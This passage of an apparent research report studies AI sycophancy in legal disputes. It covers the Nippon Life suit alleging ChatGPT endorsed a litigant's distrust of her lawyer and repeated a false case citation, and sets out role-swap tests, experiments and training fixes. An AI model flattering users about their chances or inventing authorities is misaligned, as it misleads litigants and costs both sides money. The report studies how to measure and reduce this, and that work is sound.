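The court files contain the dismissal, Dela Torre's filings and the judge's refusal, but the conversation with ChatGPT is only alleged. Bayles (2026), in *ChatGPT Suit Points To Ups And Downs Of Pro Se AI Use*, reports that it is unclear how Nippon learned of the gaslighting question. Dela Torre had complained in a court filing that Nippon was demanding her login details. She did not respond to Bayles's request for comment.

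The evidence that she used ChatGPT to draft documents is better. Some of her filings have the same "scales of justice" symbol in their headings as ChatGPT's answers. One filing cites a 2013 federal decision, *Carr v. Gateway*, that Nippon could not find. When Nippon asked ChatGPT about the case, ChatGPT gave the same false citation. Bayles found a real case of that name, which the Illinois Supreme Court decided in 2011. Dela Torre has described ChatGPT as a tool for people like her who have no lawyer.

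Even if every allegation is true, ChatGPT's agreement may have changed little. Four days before the alleged exchange, Dela Torre told her lawyer that she wanted to challenge the settlement, so ChatGPT did not give her the idea, though it may have kept her from dropping it. Nippon does not allege that ChatGPT told her she would win or estimated her chances. It alleges that she could not have filed so much without ChatGPT's help, but any assistant that drafts quickly would have made this possible, whether or not it flattered her.

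It is also hard to tell whether the alleged answer was sycophantic. Stanford Law School treats it as an example of a system adopting the conclusion its user wanted. Dela Torre's question did suggest the answer, but nobody has published the letter or the full reply, or shown what ChatGPT would have said about the same letter to someone with no stake in it. Nippon describes the reply as mostly about the letter's tone, but a lawyer can be dismissive and still be right that a case is closed. If ChatGPT judged the tone fairly and didn't add that the legal advice was probably correct, it could have misled her without saying anything false.

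The exchange would have taken place about three months before the GPT-4o update that OpenAI withdrew for sycophancy, so that update can't explain it. Nippon's explanation is that OpenAI designed ChatGPT to keep users talking in order to collect training data.

### OpenAI's answer

OpenAI asked the court to dismiss the suit in May 2026. RTÉ's *OpenAI says ChatGPT is not a lawyer, asks to dismiss lawsuit* quotes the company's argument that ChatGPT "neither has nor uses any degree of legal knowledge or skill" and so can't practise law. OpenAI also argued that Dela Torre was entitled to represent herself and to use ChatGPT to do so, and that the judge in her cases should decide whether her arguments were proper. It added that users agree not to treat ChatGPT's answers as a substitute for professional advice. According to the summary on Law360's *Nippon Life Insurance Company of America v. OpenAI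 Foundation et al* (2026), OpenAI says Nippon should direct its complaint at people who misuse ChatGPT.

Nippon replied that a company is responsible for the tools it makes, and that the way OpenAI trained the model showed its intent. The case was still pending on 9 October 2026 (Kalish, 2026, *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*).

A ruling may reveal little about sycophancy. Nippon's claims are for interfering with a contract, aiding an abuse of the court process and practising law without a licence. OpenAI could win because a chatbot can't form legal intent, even if ChatGPT flattered Dela Torre heavily. It could also lose the licensing claim even if ChatGPT's advice was candid and correct, because practising law without a licence is illegal whether the advice is good or bad.

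The Miami Herald editorial *All rise! ChatGPT stands accused of practicing law without a license* describes asking ChatGPT whether OpenAI or Nippon would win. ChatGPT said that this was impossible to predict, then gave OpenAI a 57.5% chance and Nippon 42.5%. The editorial joked that ChatGPT had favoured itself. The figures add up to 100%, as they should in any single answer. To find out whether ChatGPT flatters litigants, someone would have to ask once on behalf of each company.

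### Why this was not a failed negotiation

Dela Torre and Nippon reached an agreement, and both had carried it out a year before she reportedly consulted ChatGPT about it. The case therefore shows two related problems rather than an impasse.

A settlement is worth less to a defendant who doubts that it will last. In the builder's dispute, the homeowner would pay up to $65,000 to avoid a trial. If he thinks there is a 10% chance that the builder will later try to reopen the settlement, and that fighting this would cost him $15,000, he will pay only $63,500. If he expected to spend the $300,000 that Nippon says it has spent, his maximum would fall to $35,000, the least the builder would accept. One case like Dela Torre's won't lead defendants to expect this of everyone, but if such attempts became common, defendants might offer less to settle, even if courts rejected all of them.

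An assistant can also weaken advice that would have corrected a client's optimism. If it tells her that her lawyer is manipulating her, she may dismiss the lawyer's bad news as readily as her opponent's. This could affect settlement more than a slightly inflated forecast would, because she may also discount what the lawyer says about the next offer.

Some distrust was reasonable, however. Dela Torre was accusing her lawyer of mistakes, so he was defending his own work when he told her that nothing had gone wrong. The Herald called his advice sensible but noted that it didn't know the details of the relationship. Getting a second opinion from an independent lawyer would have been normal, and an assistant could have suggested it.

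### What lawyers and judges report

Other lawyers describe similar distrust during negotiations. In Law360's *How AI Became The 'Backseat Driver' In Settlement Talks*, attorneys say that clients' use of AI has made cases harder to resolve because it gives clients unrealistic expectations, introduces inaccurate or irrelevant case law, and leads clients to second-guess their lawyers more often. This is the most direct testimony that AI hinders settlement, because these lawyers hear both what their clients expect and what the other side offers.

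Lawyers see less of what their self-represented opponents believe. For *Big Law Grapples With AI-Fueled Pro Se Surge, Rising Legal Costs*, Strom (2026) spoke to two lawyers who defend companies. Kristin White, who handles employment claims, said cases against self-represented plaintiffs cost 10% to 15% more to defend than usual, partly because the plaintiffs demand larger settlements. Minh Vu, who handles disability access claims, described opponents who answered her filings within an hour and didn't worry about the cost or time of a fight. Strom adds that invented cases can convince these litigants that their position is strong.

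Larger demands could mean that AI inflated people's estimates, but there are other explanations. Cheaper litigation also raises demands, as in the builder's case, even if nobody's estimates change. White compared these plaintiffs with ones who had lawyers, but people without lawyers may have made large demands before chatbots existed. A fairer comparison would be with self-represented plaintiffs from 2019. White and Vu's team had at least seven such cases between them, too few to show a general pattern.

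James Tyminski, a defence lawyer in Ohio, described a different kind of loss to Law360 Pulse. A plaintiff without a lawyer filed five or six very long amended complaints, which he thinks AI helped to write. The court struck out most of them and then dismissed her case. Tyminski believed she would have recovered something if a lawyer had brought the case. If he is right, her claim had some settlement value and she lost it through poor drafting. That could happen even to someone with a realistic view of their chances.

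According to Law360's *Attys Urged To Challenge Clients Who Demand AI Research*, a federal judge in Connecticut told lawyers at a sanctions hearing that AI is no substitute for professional judgement because it "aims to please" and can misstate the law. The judge was talking about clients who insist that their lawyers use AI for legal research. The remark supports the view that assistants flatter lawyers' clients, but it wasn't about settlement.

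Mediators are better placed than lawyers to see whether AI makes it harder for two people to agree, since they talk to both. Family Law's *Family Mediation Council warns separating couples against relying on AI* reports the council's concern about people relying on AI for divorce decisions. The warning suggests that mediators see a problem, but it can't show how many couples would have agreed without AI.

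Legal-aid lawyers have less to gain from criticising AI, because they don't charge their clients and already have more requests than they can meet. Angela Tripp of the Legal Services Corporation, which funds legal aid in the United States, told Bayles that these lawyers spend all day telling people "No, you can't do that", and that AI can't do this part of the job. She added that reasonable people in her field disagree widely about how far to encourage its use. In 2022 her organisation reported 1.9 million requests for help a year, half of which it turned down for lack of resources. Without a flattering assistant, the people turned down may get no advice at all.

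### People who say AI helped them

Nan Zhong, a software engineering manager at Google, sued four universities for racial discrimination after they rejected his son. He had first approached about 80 lawyers and legal organisations, but none took the case. He and his son used AI to draft their complaints in early 2025, and he told Law360 Pulse that the technology was "a game changer" for someone with no legal training who speaks English as a second language. They have since partly defeated a motion to dismiss one of the suits.

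Some of the lawyers refused because they didn't want to take on much richer opponents, and others because they feared threats, so a refusal didn't reliably indicate a weak claim. An assistant that helps with any claim is useful to people turned away for these reasons, but it also encourages people whose claims are hopeless.

Zhong also said that when the universities' lawyers threatened to make him pay their legal costs, AI "instantly called it out" and helped him push back successfully. If the threat was empty, the assistant corrected a fear that might have led him to drop the case or settle for too little. But a sycophantic assistant would probably also call a serious threat a bluff, and a litigant who believed it could end up owing the other side's costs. Zhong's account can't show whether his assistant was sycophantic, because the agreeable answer seems to have been correct in his case.

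Similarly, clients who second-guess their lawyers are sometimes right. The builder's contingency-fee lawyer, for example, would gain from a $20,000 settlement that the builder should refuse. If an assistant tells her the offer is too low, her lawyer may well complain that her expectations are unrealistic, even though the assistant is right.

### How much weight these accounts can bear

Lawyers are more likely to notice an assistant's influence when a client disagrees with them. Suppose 100 of a lawyer's clients ask an assistant about an offer. Ten become more stubborn, 20 become more willing to accept, and the rest don't change their minds. The lawyer will remember long arguments with the ten, but the 20 will just seem sensible, and some may never mention the assistant. The lawyer could then honestly report that AI hinders settlement when it had helped more often than it hindered. This is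 a real possibility, given that Conlon and Schwardmann's sycophantic assistant brought people's choices closer together.

Public records are similarly skewed. Strom cites a database of rulings on improper use of AI, which recorded 52 decisions in February 2026, up from two in February 2025. No database tracks how often people without lawyers win with AI's help. A tenant who accepts $1,000 on an assistant's advice leaves no court record and is unlikely to make the news.

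Lawyers also sell the advice that assistants give away or charge little for, so they have a reason to stress the assistants' faults. But their complaints about overconfidence fit the experiments in which agreeable assistants left people surer of themselves, and few other people see why a client refuses an offer. Their accounts are good evidence that AI sometimes gets in the way of a settlement, but very weak evidence of how often this happens or of AI's net effect.

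Chat records would be better evidence than anyone's memory, but courts disagree about when an opponent may see them. Bayles describes a New York ruling that a defendant's chats with Claude about a criminal investigation were not confidential, partly because Claude was not his lawyer. Judges in Michigan and Colorado have protected the chats of people representing themselves. The risk of disclosure also matters for bargaining. The MBA students who listed the weaknesses in their own case settled more often, but they knew nobody would show the list to the other side. A tenant who asks an assistant what is wrong with her claim can't be sure her landlord will never read the answer.

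## Measuring the harm and testing it directly

Even complete chat records wouldn't show what a litigant would have done without an assistant's advice. To learn that, researchers have to compare similar disputes in which people received different advice. No study described so far has made this comparison for every step from an assistant agreeing with a litigant to a failed settlement. The proposal below would do so, mostly with methods that researchers have already tried separately.

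### Six measures

| Measure | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Inflation | Users' average estimate of their own chances with a sycophantic assistant, minus the average with an equally informative one that isn't sycophantic |
| Role-swap gap | The chance of winning a model gives the plaintiff, plus the chance it gives the defendant, minus 100% |
| Calibration error | The difference between the forecast chance and the share of cases won, averaged over groups of similar forecasts |
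| Cost of refused offers | The offer a plaintiff refused, minus the later award after costs, averaged over all refusals |
| Added impasse | The impasse rate with a sycophantic assistant, minus the rate with an equally informative one that isn't sycophantic |
| Settlements later attacked | The share of settlements that a party tries to undo within two years |

Suppose tenants put their chances of winning at 60% with no assistant, 57% after talking to an ordinary one and 52% after talking to a candid one. The ordinary assistant lowered their estimates by 3 percentage points, but its inflation is still 5 points, the gap between its result and the candid assistant's. The first difference shows whether tenants forecast better with the assistant than alone, and the second shows how much its developer could still fix. If the size of the award is also uncertain, the same calculation works with expected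 awards in dollars.

The California study of rejected offers counted how often a refusal turned out badly, which partly depends on luck. The average amount gained or lost by refusing is a fairer measure. If several builders each refuse $40,000 and have an even chance of winning $100,000 at a cost of $15,000, about half will do better than the offer, but the average result will be $35,000, or $5,000 less than they refused. For defendants, the equivalent is what they finally paid, including costs, minus the demand they turned down. These averages include only disputes that reach judgment, where optimists are over-represented, so changes in the average are more informative than its level.

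Researchers measuring how often people challenge their settlements need a long follow-up period, because Dela Torre tried to reopen hers a year after signing it. They should also count challenges per settlement, not per dispute. Otherwise an assistant that prevented settlements would appear to make them more durable, because there would be fewer to challenge.

### What added impasse costs

A simple price for the harm is:

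Cost per dispute = added impasse × (Cp + Cd)

In the builder's $100,000 dispute, inflating one side's estimate by 10 percentage points raised the impasse rate from 6.7% to 15.9%. A trial costs the two sides $30,000 together, so the extra impasses cost about $2,760 per dispute, averaged over all disputes. Inflating both sides' estimates raises that average to about $7,250.

This price excludes money that moves from one side to the other, such as what an optimistic builder gains from the homeowner through better terms. It also excludes delay, stress, the court's own costs and any value of a public ruling.

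The formula treats settlement as free, so its estimate is somewhat too high. In the 1997 motorcycle experiment by Babcock and colleagues, an impasse cost a pair $50,000, and impasse was 30 percentage points more common among pairs that had not listed their weaknesses. The formula gives a cost of about $15,100 per pair for that difference. Average fees actually differed by $13,830, because pairs that settled had usually paid for a few rounds first. If researchers know what people spent, they should compare those amounts instead.

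Attacks on settlements should be counted separately. If 2% of settlements are attacked and each attack costs the other side $15,000, that adds an average of $300 per settlement.

### The role-swap test

The role-swap gap is the cheapest measure because it needs no participants. A tester gives a model the same statement of facts twice, posing once as the plaintiff and once as the defendant, and each time asks for the user's chance of winning. If the model gives the plaintiff 70% and the defendant 65%, the chances add up to 135%, so the gap is 35 percentage points. If both parties believed the model, their estimates of the plaintiff's chance would differ by the same amount, and they could no longer settle the builder's dispute, where the limit is 30 points.

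A further run in a neutral voice, with the parties identified only by letters, shows how much of the gap comes from each side. If the model gives the plaintiff a 50% chance in this run, it inflated the plaintiff's chance by 20 points and the defendant's by 15 in the earlier runs. The tester should also use the neutral voice to ask for each side's chance in separate conversations, because some models may give two opposite outcomes a total of more than 100% even when the user takes neither side, and that excess isn't sycophancy.

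*Self-Blinding and Counterfactual Self-Simulation Mitigate Biases and Sycophancy in Large Language Models* (Christian and Mazor, 2026) reports the closest existing test. Christian and Mazor wrote 60 disputes about matters such as overhanging trees, loans and custody, and told each from both parties' points of view. Every prompt contained both accounts. Only their order and the labels "my side" and "their side" changed, so differences in wording could not explain the results. GPT-4.1 favoured the user on average but leaned towards the other party in a minority of disputes. Telling it not to be sycophantic made it biased against the user. An average gap near zero could therefore result from large errors in opposite directions cancelling out, so testers should also report how many cases have a large gap either way. A legal version would have to ask for the chances of winning and likely awards,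 since the models in this test only chose a side.

Stanford Law School's preference-sensitivity test adds a user who hints at the answer she hopes for. The tester checks whether the hint changes the model's forecast, the legal sources it relies on or the next step it recommends. Combining this test with the role swap separates the effect of being the plaintiff from the effect of sounding hopeful. Some users should also say they expect to lose. A model that echoes its users would give them more pessimistic forecasts, while one that encourages everybody would not.

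The second step of the Stanford test is to change a fact that matters. In this case, that could mean adding an email in which the builder accepted a lower price. The model should then lower its estimate of her chances by about the same amount, no matter who is asking. A model that told everyone 50% would have no role-swap gap, but it would fail this check because its estimate wouldn't change. Stanford Law School also counts reflexive disagreement as a defect and scores a refusal to engage as an answer.

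The tester should ask for an assessment rather than help with an argument. *Advising or Convincing?* (2026) found that every model would argue either side of a policy question on request, but that models responded less to a user's stated preference when the user wanted advice. A request for a demand letter would therefore mostly measure whether the model follows instructions. Asking for the letter first and the odds afterwards would still be worthwhile in some runs, to see whether drafting one side's case raises the model's forecast for that side.

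Single questions can give a misleading picture of what a model will advise in conversation. In *People prefer AI to human advice in multi-turn conversations*, the model gave everything to charity in all 20 attempts when asked on its own how to split the £97 prize. In live chats it adjusted to the users, and when it suggested an amount, the average was £36.70, almost the same as human advisers suggested.

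Each voice therefore also needs a version of about ten turns in which the user objects to the forecast. Yang and colleagues used four increasingly strong objections on mathematical and medical questions: a plain denial, an appeal to credibility, a justification and a citation. The objections should sound like a real user's. Kim and Khashabi (2025), in *Challenging the Evaluator*, found that models were more likely to endorse a counterargument when it came in a user's follow-up than when both arguments were presented together, and that casual feedback swayed them more than formal criticism. An objection like "No, he's lying about the carpet" might change a forecast more than a careful legal argument would.

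A user's past conversations often make a model more sycophantic (*Interaction Context Often Increases Sycophancy in LLMs*, 2025), so testers have reason to run the test both with and without them. They should use the consumer apps, which Klem and Peters generally found more sycophantic than the programming interfaces. It is less clear whether they need to vary how long a model reasons. Wang (2026), in *Measuring Moral Sycophancy Is Harder Than It Looks*, found less sycophancy about two-sided quarrels in DeepSeek R1, a model that reasons before it answers. But when Conlon and Schwardmann varied how much three models reasoned, sycophancy changed by only a few percentage points and in no consistent direction.

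The 461 cases in *DLawBench*, the legal-consultation benchmark by Zhang and colleagues, could supply the disputes, because they give both the client's and the court's version of each fact. If every voice uses the court's version, the gap measures sycophancy. If each party gives their own version, the gap also includes the effect of whatever they leave out or get wrong. Subtracting the first gap from the second gives the part of the problem that would remain even if the model never flattered anyone. Testers would have to write the opponents' versions themselves, since the benchmark has only one client per case.

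### Forecasts against decided cases

A model can have no role-swap gap and still be badly wrong, for instance if it tells both the builder and the homeowner that the homeowner has a 90% chance of winning when her chance is 50%. Testers have to compare forecasts with court decisions to catch this kind of error.

Some of the error in a model's forecasts can be measured without court decisions. If exactly one side wins each case, the chances a model gives its users should average 50% when both sides of every case ask. Any excess over 50% equals half the average role-swap gap. The effect on accuracy can be measured with the Brier score, a standard measure of forecasting. It is the average squared difference between the forecast and the result, counting a win as 1 and a loss as 0, so lower is better. A model that gives both sides a 75% chance scores 0.31 whoever wins, compared with 0.25 if it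 gives both 50%.

Models may also remember old cases instead of forecasting them. *Leakage, Recall and the Limits of Temporal Holdouts* (2026), an audit of forecasts about whether cancer trials would be completed, deals with this by using outcomes from after the models' training data ended. The latest training cutoff among its models was June 2026, for Claude Opus 5.5, so only results from July onwards were safe for all of them. The audit also compares each model with a baseline that gives every trial the same chance of completion, based on past rates. A legal test should do the same with plaintiffs' average win rate, because a model that can't beat that baseline adds no information about the individual case.

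For older cases, testers can remove names and citations. In *Commit or Abstain?* (2026), the strongest models could often identify a court's holding from the citation alone, but anonymising the cases lowered accuracy by only 0.5 to 5.7 percentage points. The small drop is reassuring, although choosing the right legal authority is a different task from forecasting who will win.

The facts must also come from before the decision. Lera and colleagues left out the filing that recorded each outcome and everything dated on or after it. They point out that many earlier studies used the facts as the court found them, which no litigant could have known beforehand. The court's versions of the facts in *DLawBench* have the same problem. They suit the role-swap test, where only the difference between voices matters, but would make a model's forecasts look more accurate than they are.

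### The missing experiment

A new version of the motorcycle case could test how an assistant's advice affects settlement. As in the original, pairs would read the same file, forecast the judge's award and bargain. Before bargaining, they would have no assistant, a default assistant, a more sycophantic one, or one that asks users to list the weaknesses in their own case. In some pairs with an assistant, both people would use it, and in others only the plaintiff or the defendant would, chosen by coin toss. This makes seven groups, including the one without assistants.

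All three assistants should use the same model and have the whole case file, so that only their instructions differ. The default and more sycophantic versions could use Conlon and Schwardmann's instructions, and the third could use Babcock and colleagues' note. Conlon and Schwardmann listed 201 considerations for their tasks and checked which ones the chatbot raised for each side. Checking the assistants against a similar list for the accident would show whether the sycophantic one was more one-sided.

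The judge's award of $30,560 is in the published paper, so a model might reproduce it from its training data and give participants the answer. To reuse the old file, the researchers would have to alter the accident and ask a judge for a new award.

After the chat, each person would privately write down a forecast, a fair settlement and the worst settlement they would accept. The sealed figures they then submit in each round would show their demands. If settlement didn't change, these measures would show whether beliefs, limits or demands had. Half the participants should also make a forecast before the chat, to show how far each person's forecast moves. The rest shouldn't, because people who have already committed to a number may be slower to change it.

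To hold drafting costs fixed, everyone would pay the same $5,000 for each round without a settlement, and people would lose access to the assistant before bargaining began. The assistant could then change what people believe but not write their offers. A later version could let people keep using the assistant during bargaining, provided that those without one had a plain drafting tool that gave no opinions.

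The experiment needs far more people than the original 49 pairs. For an 80% chance of detecting a real difference between two impasse rates, p₁ and p₂, at the usual 5% significance level, the number of pairs in each group is roughly:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] ÷ (p₂ − p₁)²

Detecting a rise from 35% to 50% takes about 167 pairs per group, or 1,169 pairs in all. Detecting a smaller rise, from 35% to 42%, would take about 755 pairs per group. Changes in forecasts are easier to detect. If the spread is the same as in the 1997 study, about 64 pairs per group would be enough to detect a $10,000 change in the gap between estimates. A researcher with less money could start by measuring forecasts, but would learn only how advice affects beliefs.

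Recruiting this many people online looks feasible. Yang and Nyarko had 344 people negotiate by text with binding offers, and Conlon and Schwardmann recruited 1,510 for an experiment that typically took an hour. Zhu and colleagues used Deliberate Lab, a platform that holds people in a lobby until their group is complete and can show an assistant's comments beside their offers. But only about 7% of Yang and Nyarko's participants failed to reach a deal, compared with 35% of the pairs without a list in the motorcycle case. A pilot should check that enough online pairs fail to settle for the formula's assumptions to hold.

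### Predictions that could fail

Sycophancy should do more damage when both sides use a sycophantic assistant. In the calculation based on the MBA students' bias, inflating the second side's estimate by 10 percentage points as well raised the impasse rate from 54% to just over 70%. The prediction is wrong if pairs with two sycophantic assistants settle as often as pairs with one. This might happen if people who know their opponent is being flattered too start to discount the flattery they receive.

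The theory also predicts more damage when trials cost less relative to the sum at stake, but only up to a point. The table shows the same calculation for a $100,000 claim at different trial costs.

| Each side's trial cost | Impasse without inflation | With 10 points on one side |
|---|---|---|
| $30,000 | 3% | 8% |
| $15,000 | 34% | 54% |
| $5,000 | 73% | 86% |

When trials cost $5,000, most of these pairs would fail to settle anyway, so an assistant can prevent fewer settlements. The experiment should therefore compare moderate fees with high ones. If sycophancy causes as many extra impasses with high fees as with moderate ones, the settlement condition probably does not explain the harm.

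A sycophantic assistant should change users' estimates before it changes their demands. A plaintiff whose forecast rises by $10,000 may raise her demand by less, or keep it the same because she wants the dispute to end. In the donation experiment, the AI affirmed what users planned to do in 87% of chats and human advisers did so in 47%, yet people gave similar amounts after both. This supports the prediction only modestly, because both kinds of adviser suggested similar amounts and participants made no forecasts. The prediction fails if the assistant raises demands without changing forecasts. It might then be changing what people consider fair, and their answers about a fair settlement would help to show this.

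A sycophantic assistant should shift novices' beliefs more than those of repeat players. A good test would give half the participants ten practice cases, in which they see the assistant's forecast and then the judge's award. This would be better than comparing tenants with insurance staff, because those groups differ in many other ways. If the participants who practiced become just as overconfident in the real case as the other half, experience of this kind doesn't teach people to discount flattery.

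The last prediction is that informative advice can outweigh flattery, as it did in most of Conlon and Schwardmann's tasks. The motorcycle case is a hard test of this because both people already have all 27 pages and the assistant can add little except law. Some assistants should therefore also have a summary of awards in similar accidents. If pairs with that assistant forecast awards at least as far apart as pairs with no assistant do, the prediction has failed for this kind of dispute.

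If the sycophantic assistant clearly raised both sides' forecasts but the two sides settled as often as before, that would be strong evidence against the whole argument. Sycophancy might still make people pay too much or accept too little, but it wouldn't be preventing settlements.

### A staggered product change

Real disputes last for months, and people get advice from several sources. Researchers could study these disputes using a product change that reaches some people earlier than others. Suppose a service for deposit disputes replaces its assistant with a less sycophantic one, region by region in random order. If the settlement rate rises from 60% to 66% in regions that have switched and from 60% to 62% in those still waiting, the new assistant accounts for about 4 percentage points of the increase. A tenant and her landlord would usually be in the same region, so this design would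 mostly measure the effect of changing both sides' advice.

The two versions should draft letters equally well, so that they differ in flattery but not in how easy they make it to pursue a claim. An ordinary model upgrade is a poor substitute because newer models are usually also better at drafting and more accurate about the law. The sycophantic GPT-4o update of April 2025 isn't much help either, since OpenAI began withdrawing it after three days. It would be wrong to give people in real disputes a more sycophantic assistant on purpose, but a staggered release of a less sycophantic one only makes some of them wait for it.

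The study would have to be large, because detecting a fall in the impasse rate from 22% to 20% takes about 6,500 disputes in each group, and more if disputes within a region resemble one another. The outcomes should come from the service's own records, because people who settle have little reason to report back. Those records could also include refused offers and attempts to undo settlements, which a half-hour experiment cannot capture.

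The mix of cases could change during the rollout, and that alone could alter the settlement rate. In Lera and colleagues' data, about a quarter of the filings with the most predictable outcomes came from cases that settled, compared with more than half of those with low to intermediate uncertainty and about a third of the most uncertain. Researchers could make a similar statistical forecast from each case file before anyone consults the assistant, then compare disputes that were about equally uncertain at the start. They could also see whether the new assistant helps most in close cases, where a small change in either side's estimate is most likely to decide whether they settle.

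## Ways to reduce the harm and what they cost

A staggered rollout requires a less sycophantic assistant, which developers can build by changing how it handles a conversation or by retraining the underlying model. Other remedies keep the same assistant but change how the two sides bargain or what the law lets a chatbot do.

### Asking about weaknesses before giving an estimate

An assistant could ask a tenant what is wrong with her case before it comments on her chances, which should keep her from becoming overconfident. In the motorcycle experiment, listing weaknesses brought forecasts closer together, while warnings about bias had no effect in earlier work. Babcock and colleagues chose this exercise because listing counterarguments had reduced overconfidence in other research.

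The assistant has to ask questions whose answers could hurt the user's case. Asking a tenant "What would your landlord show the judge?" may bring up an invoice that helps the landlord, while asking "Has your landlord ignored your messages?" invites another grievance. Models don't reliably ask the first kind of question. Zhang and colleagues describe a model that asked a client questions aimed only at confirming his theory, and Claude Opus 4.7 asked only 35.5% of the questions that experts thought necessary. A fixed list of questions for each common kind of dispute might work better than letting the model choose.

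The exercise may also fail with people who are deeply invested in a dispute, as it did with practising litigators. The assistant could undo the benefit by reassuring the tenant about each weakness as she mentions it, so it should not comment until she has finished.

### Hiding which side is asking

A developer can also reduce sycophancy by hiding from the model which party is the user. Christian and Mazor tested this on 60 disputes by giving each model the verdict of a copy of itself that saw the parties only under labels such as "Person D" and "Person Q". This reduced bias towards the user far more than telling the model to ignore who was asking, but some bias remained because the models didn't always accept the blinded verdict. GPT-4.1 accepted 83% of the verdicts that favoured the user and 76% of those that didn't. A legal assistant should therefore show the user the blinded verdict without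 letting the model revise it. The software should also request that verdict automatically, since the models rarely consulted a blinded copy on their own and often gave it too little information when they did.

A neutral account is fairly simple to produce. *Receptiveness, Not Sycophancy* (2026) includes an instruction for rewriting a first-person story as one about Person A and Person B, keeping every material fact and adding none. The rewritten story ends with the question of whether Person A acted wrongly. In a legal version, the question could be how likely a court is to order Person B to pay.

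In *Ask Don't Tell*, Dubois, Ududec and colleagues (2026) tested GPT-4o, GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 on 440 versions of 40 debatable questions. Rewriting "I believe" as "the user believes" reduced sycophancy only slightly, probably because the prompt still included the user's opinion. Turning the claim into a question worked much better, and better than an instruction not to be sycophantic. It worked best when a separate model did the rewriting and the answering model received only the question. The topics ranged from hobbies to medicine but did not include law.

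Users can reduce some of the harm themselves. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) reports that some ChatGPT users already ask questions that don't hint at the answer they want. A tenant in a dispute with her landlord could open a new conversation and ask about "a tenant" and "a landlord" without saying which she is.

Another option is to have the model work out what it would answer if the user had suggested the opposite. Bhalla and Gligorić found that this brought sycophancy close to zero in most models, and that Claude Sonnet 4.6 still responded to real evidence. But Claude Haiku 4.5 overcorrected. When users were certain the answer was yes, Haiku was only about 0.4 times as likely to answer yes as when they were certain it was no.

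None of these methods supplies missing facts. If the tenant leaves out the red wine, the case for "Person A" will still look strong. The assistant therefore needs to ask its questions before it writes the neutral account.

### Base rates, ranges and offers

An assistant can start its estimate from a base rate, the share of similar claims that succeed. This gives both sides the same starting point. Suppose the builder puts her chance of winning at 70% and the homeowner puts it at 35%, which is too far apart for them to settle. If each moves halfway towards a base rate of 50%, their estimates become 60% and 42.5%, which is close enough for them to settle.

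The right base rate is hard to find, and an irrelevant one could mislead a user as badly as flattery. In Lera and colleagues' data, plaintiffs won a third of the federal cases that didn't settle. That figure counts every dismissal as a loss and is of very little use for judging a deposit claim in a small-claims court.

A range is more honest than a single number, but each side may remember the end it prefers. If the assistant tells both the builder and the homeowner that her chance of winning is between 40% and 60%, their estimates could differ by as much as 20 percentage points, which still leaves room to settle. With a range of 30% to 70%, their estimates could differ by 40 points, which would be too far apart to settle. An assistant that widens its range to be cautious can therefore do harm, and it should always give a middle figure as well.

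The assistant can then help the user judge an offer. The plaintiff's break-even chance is:

(offer + her trial costs) ÷ the award if she wins

If the homeowner offers $45,000, the builder's break-even chance of winning is 60%, so she would do better at trial on average only if her chance is higher. This calculation affects how she turns her confidence into demands, and it works even if she doesn't trust the assistant's forecast. It won't help if she is already convinced that her chance is 75%. It also compares the offer only with a trial, when she could make a counteroffer instead. The homeowner might pay as much as $65,000, so it would be poor advice to tell the builder to take $45,000 at once.

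### One question answered two ways

Suppose the landlord offers the tenant $1,000 of her $2,400 deposit. She tells her assistant that the offer is an insult and that she is certain to win, and asks whether she should refuse it.

A sycophantic assistant might reply: "You're right to be upset. Landlords can't charge for ordinary wear, and your text message is strong evidence. You have every reason to hold out for the full amount."

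A better assistant would first ask what the landlord could show a judge and whether anyone photographed the carpet when she moved in. She answers that he has an invoice and there are no photographs. The assistant could then reply: "I'd put your chance of getting the full deposit back at about 50%, and probably between 40% and 60%. After about $300 in fees and lost work, a hearing is worth around $900 to you on average. His offer is slightly better, and you'd need a chance above 54% for court to be worth more. You could still ask for more, and I can draft a reply proposing $1,200."

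The second reply doesn't tell her she is wrong to be angry, and it still helps her bargain. It also gives figures she can check and that the landlord's assistant ought to agree with.

### Training models to be less sycophantic

Changes to the conversation work only where a developer or user makes them. Training changes the model itself, so the model should agree with users less wherever they use it.

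After withdrawing the sycophantic GPT-4o update, OpenAI scored its next models' replies to realistic conversations for sycophancy and used the scores to reward less sycophantic replies in training. According to OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card* (2025), the average sycophancy score fell from 0.145 for GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model and 0.040 for the version that reasons before answering. In early tests on real traffic, sycophancy became 69% less common for free users and 75% less common for paying users.

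Anthropic built training conversations from the situations in which Claude had given in to users asking about relationships, such as when they supplied a lot of one-sided detail. Claude Opus 4.7 was sycophantic half as often as Opus 4.6 on relationship questions, and it also improved in other areas. This is encouraging for legal disputes, where users also supply a lot of one-sided detail. But much else changed between the two models, and Anthropic doesn't claim the new training data caused the improvement.

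Both companies graded their own models, and neither measured forecasts of legal cases. Conlon and Schwardmann found no significant trend since 2024 in how far models' arguments favoured the user. So training may have reduced open agreement more than it reduced the one-sided choice of arguments. That one-sidedness may matter more, because in Rathje and colleagues' experiment it was one-sided facts that made people more certain.

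A less sycophantic model need not be less accurate. In *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, an "objective" persona and a strongly sycophantic one were about equally accurate on neutral questions. When users pushed back, the objective persona changed its answer within the first two turns 923 times, compared with 2,728 times for the sycophantic one.

Training against sycophancy can, however, make a model less responsive to good evidence. Ma, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating*, trained four small open models to keep a correct answer when a user objected without giving a reason. Three of the models improved on all four sets of questions, but in nine of those 12 cases they also became less likely, on at least one measure, to correct a wrong answer when given real evidence. In the worst case, Llama 3.1 gave in to baseless objections 33 percentage points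 less often but accepted good evidence about 50 points less often. Training models both to resist baseless objections and to accept good evidence reduced this problem but did not eliminate it.

Even before this training, all four models were less likely to correct themselves when the user stated the evidence as their own claim than when it appeared as a reference note. This is a particular problem in disputes, where the user supplies nearly all the evidence. If the tenant finds a dated photograph of the stain, her assistant should raise its estimate rather than treat the photograph as more pressure.

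Better training may help. *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway* (2026) describes a training set with equal numbers of users who are right and users who are wrong, so that the model can't succeed by always disagreeing. In *Pressure, What Pressure?*, Mohsin, Bilal and colleagues (2026) rewarded five things separately, including resistance to pressure, faithfulness to the context and factual accuracy. This cut sycophancy by up to 17 points on one test of whether a user's hint changes the answer. A version of either method for legal disputes should include people who have good claims but expect to lose.

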